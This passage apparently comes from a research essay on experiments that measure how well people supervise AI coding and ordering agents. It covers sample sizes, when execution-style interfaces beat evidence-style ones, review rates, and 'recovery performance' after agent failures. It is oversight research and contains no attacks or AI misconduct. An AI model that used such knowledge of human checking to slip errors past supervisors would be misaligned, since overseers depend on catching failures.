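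Errors should be rare, and the first should come late, after participants have had time to grow used to a reliable agent. This makes the experiment expensive, because each person supplies only one first failure. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who catch the error with two versions, the number needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To distinguish 60 per cent from 40 per cent takes about 94 people for each version, or 282 in all. To distinguish 50 from 40 would take about 384 for each.

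The lumberjack effect predicts that the execution version will give the best results when the agent is right and the worst when it is wrong. Even then, it might be the best choice overall. Let G be its advantage over the evidence version on routine orders and L its disadvantage on orders with an error. If the agent is wrong in a share e of cases, the two versions produce equally many correct results when

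e = G / (G + L)

Suppose participants get 95 per cent of routine orders right with the execution version and 85 per cent with the evidence version. For orders with an error, they get 30 per cent right with the execution version and 60 per cent with the evidence version. G is then 10 and L is 30, so the execution version does better when the agent is wrong in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. This treats all mistakes as equally serious. If missing an error is three times as serious as a mistake on a routine order, the limit falls to 10 per cent.

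The researchers should also record how much checking each version requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 per cent and the other 29.6 per cent.

At the end, the agent would stop working, and participants would handle the remaining orders from the raw records. Comparing their scores with those of people who had worked by hand throughout would measure return-to-manual performance in the older sense. An afternoon is long enough to test whether participants have lost track of the orders, but not whether people lose skills over months.

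Such an experiment would still leave out part of the supervisor's job. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they supervise in advance, by setting limits and planning with the agent, as well as by watching it and reviewing its work. A developer who expects to miss errors can keep the agent away from the live database. An experiment with fixed permissions would not measure whether developers take that precaution.

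### Taking over without knowing how

Researchers who measure return-to-manual performance assume that the person could do the task before it was automated. A pilot, for example, can fly the aircraft if the autopilot fails. But the shop's manager, who can't program, might have a coding agent repair the checkout page. If the agent fails, the manager will score zero at repairing the page by hand, just as they would have if they had never used the agent. A test of manual performance would therefore show no harm from automation, however badly the manager had lost track of the work.

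The manager can still stop the agent, restore an earlier version, restart the agent with different instructions or call a programmer. The useful measure for such a supervisor is recovery performance, meaning how often, how quickly and how completely the person returns the work to an acceptable state by these means. Researchers could compare it across degrees of automation, as they do manual performance. A manager who approved each change might be more likely to know which version last worked than one who saw only the finished page.

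Restoring the earlier version does not always undo the damage. If the faulty page charged customers twice, they still need refunds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats consequences that survive a restoration as a separate kind of damage, and proposes measuring the remaining effects and their cost. A test of recovery should therefore include a failure with effects outside the project, and check whether the supervisor finds those effects.

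Restarting the agent can work even if the supervisor never learns what went wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, including the four who kept asking it to debug or check their code and later scored 24 per cent on the quiz. Recovering this way requires an assistant that can eventually solve the problem, so a test should include at least one error that the agent repeats after every restart, and should count stopping and calling a programmer as a success.
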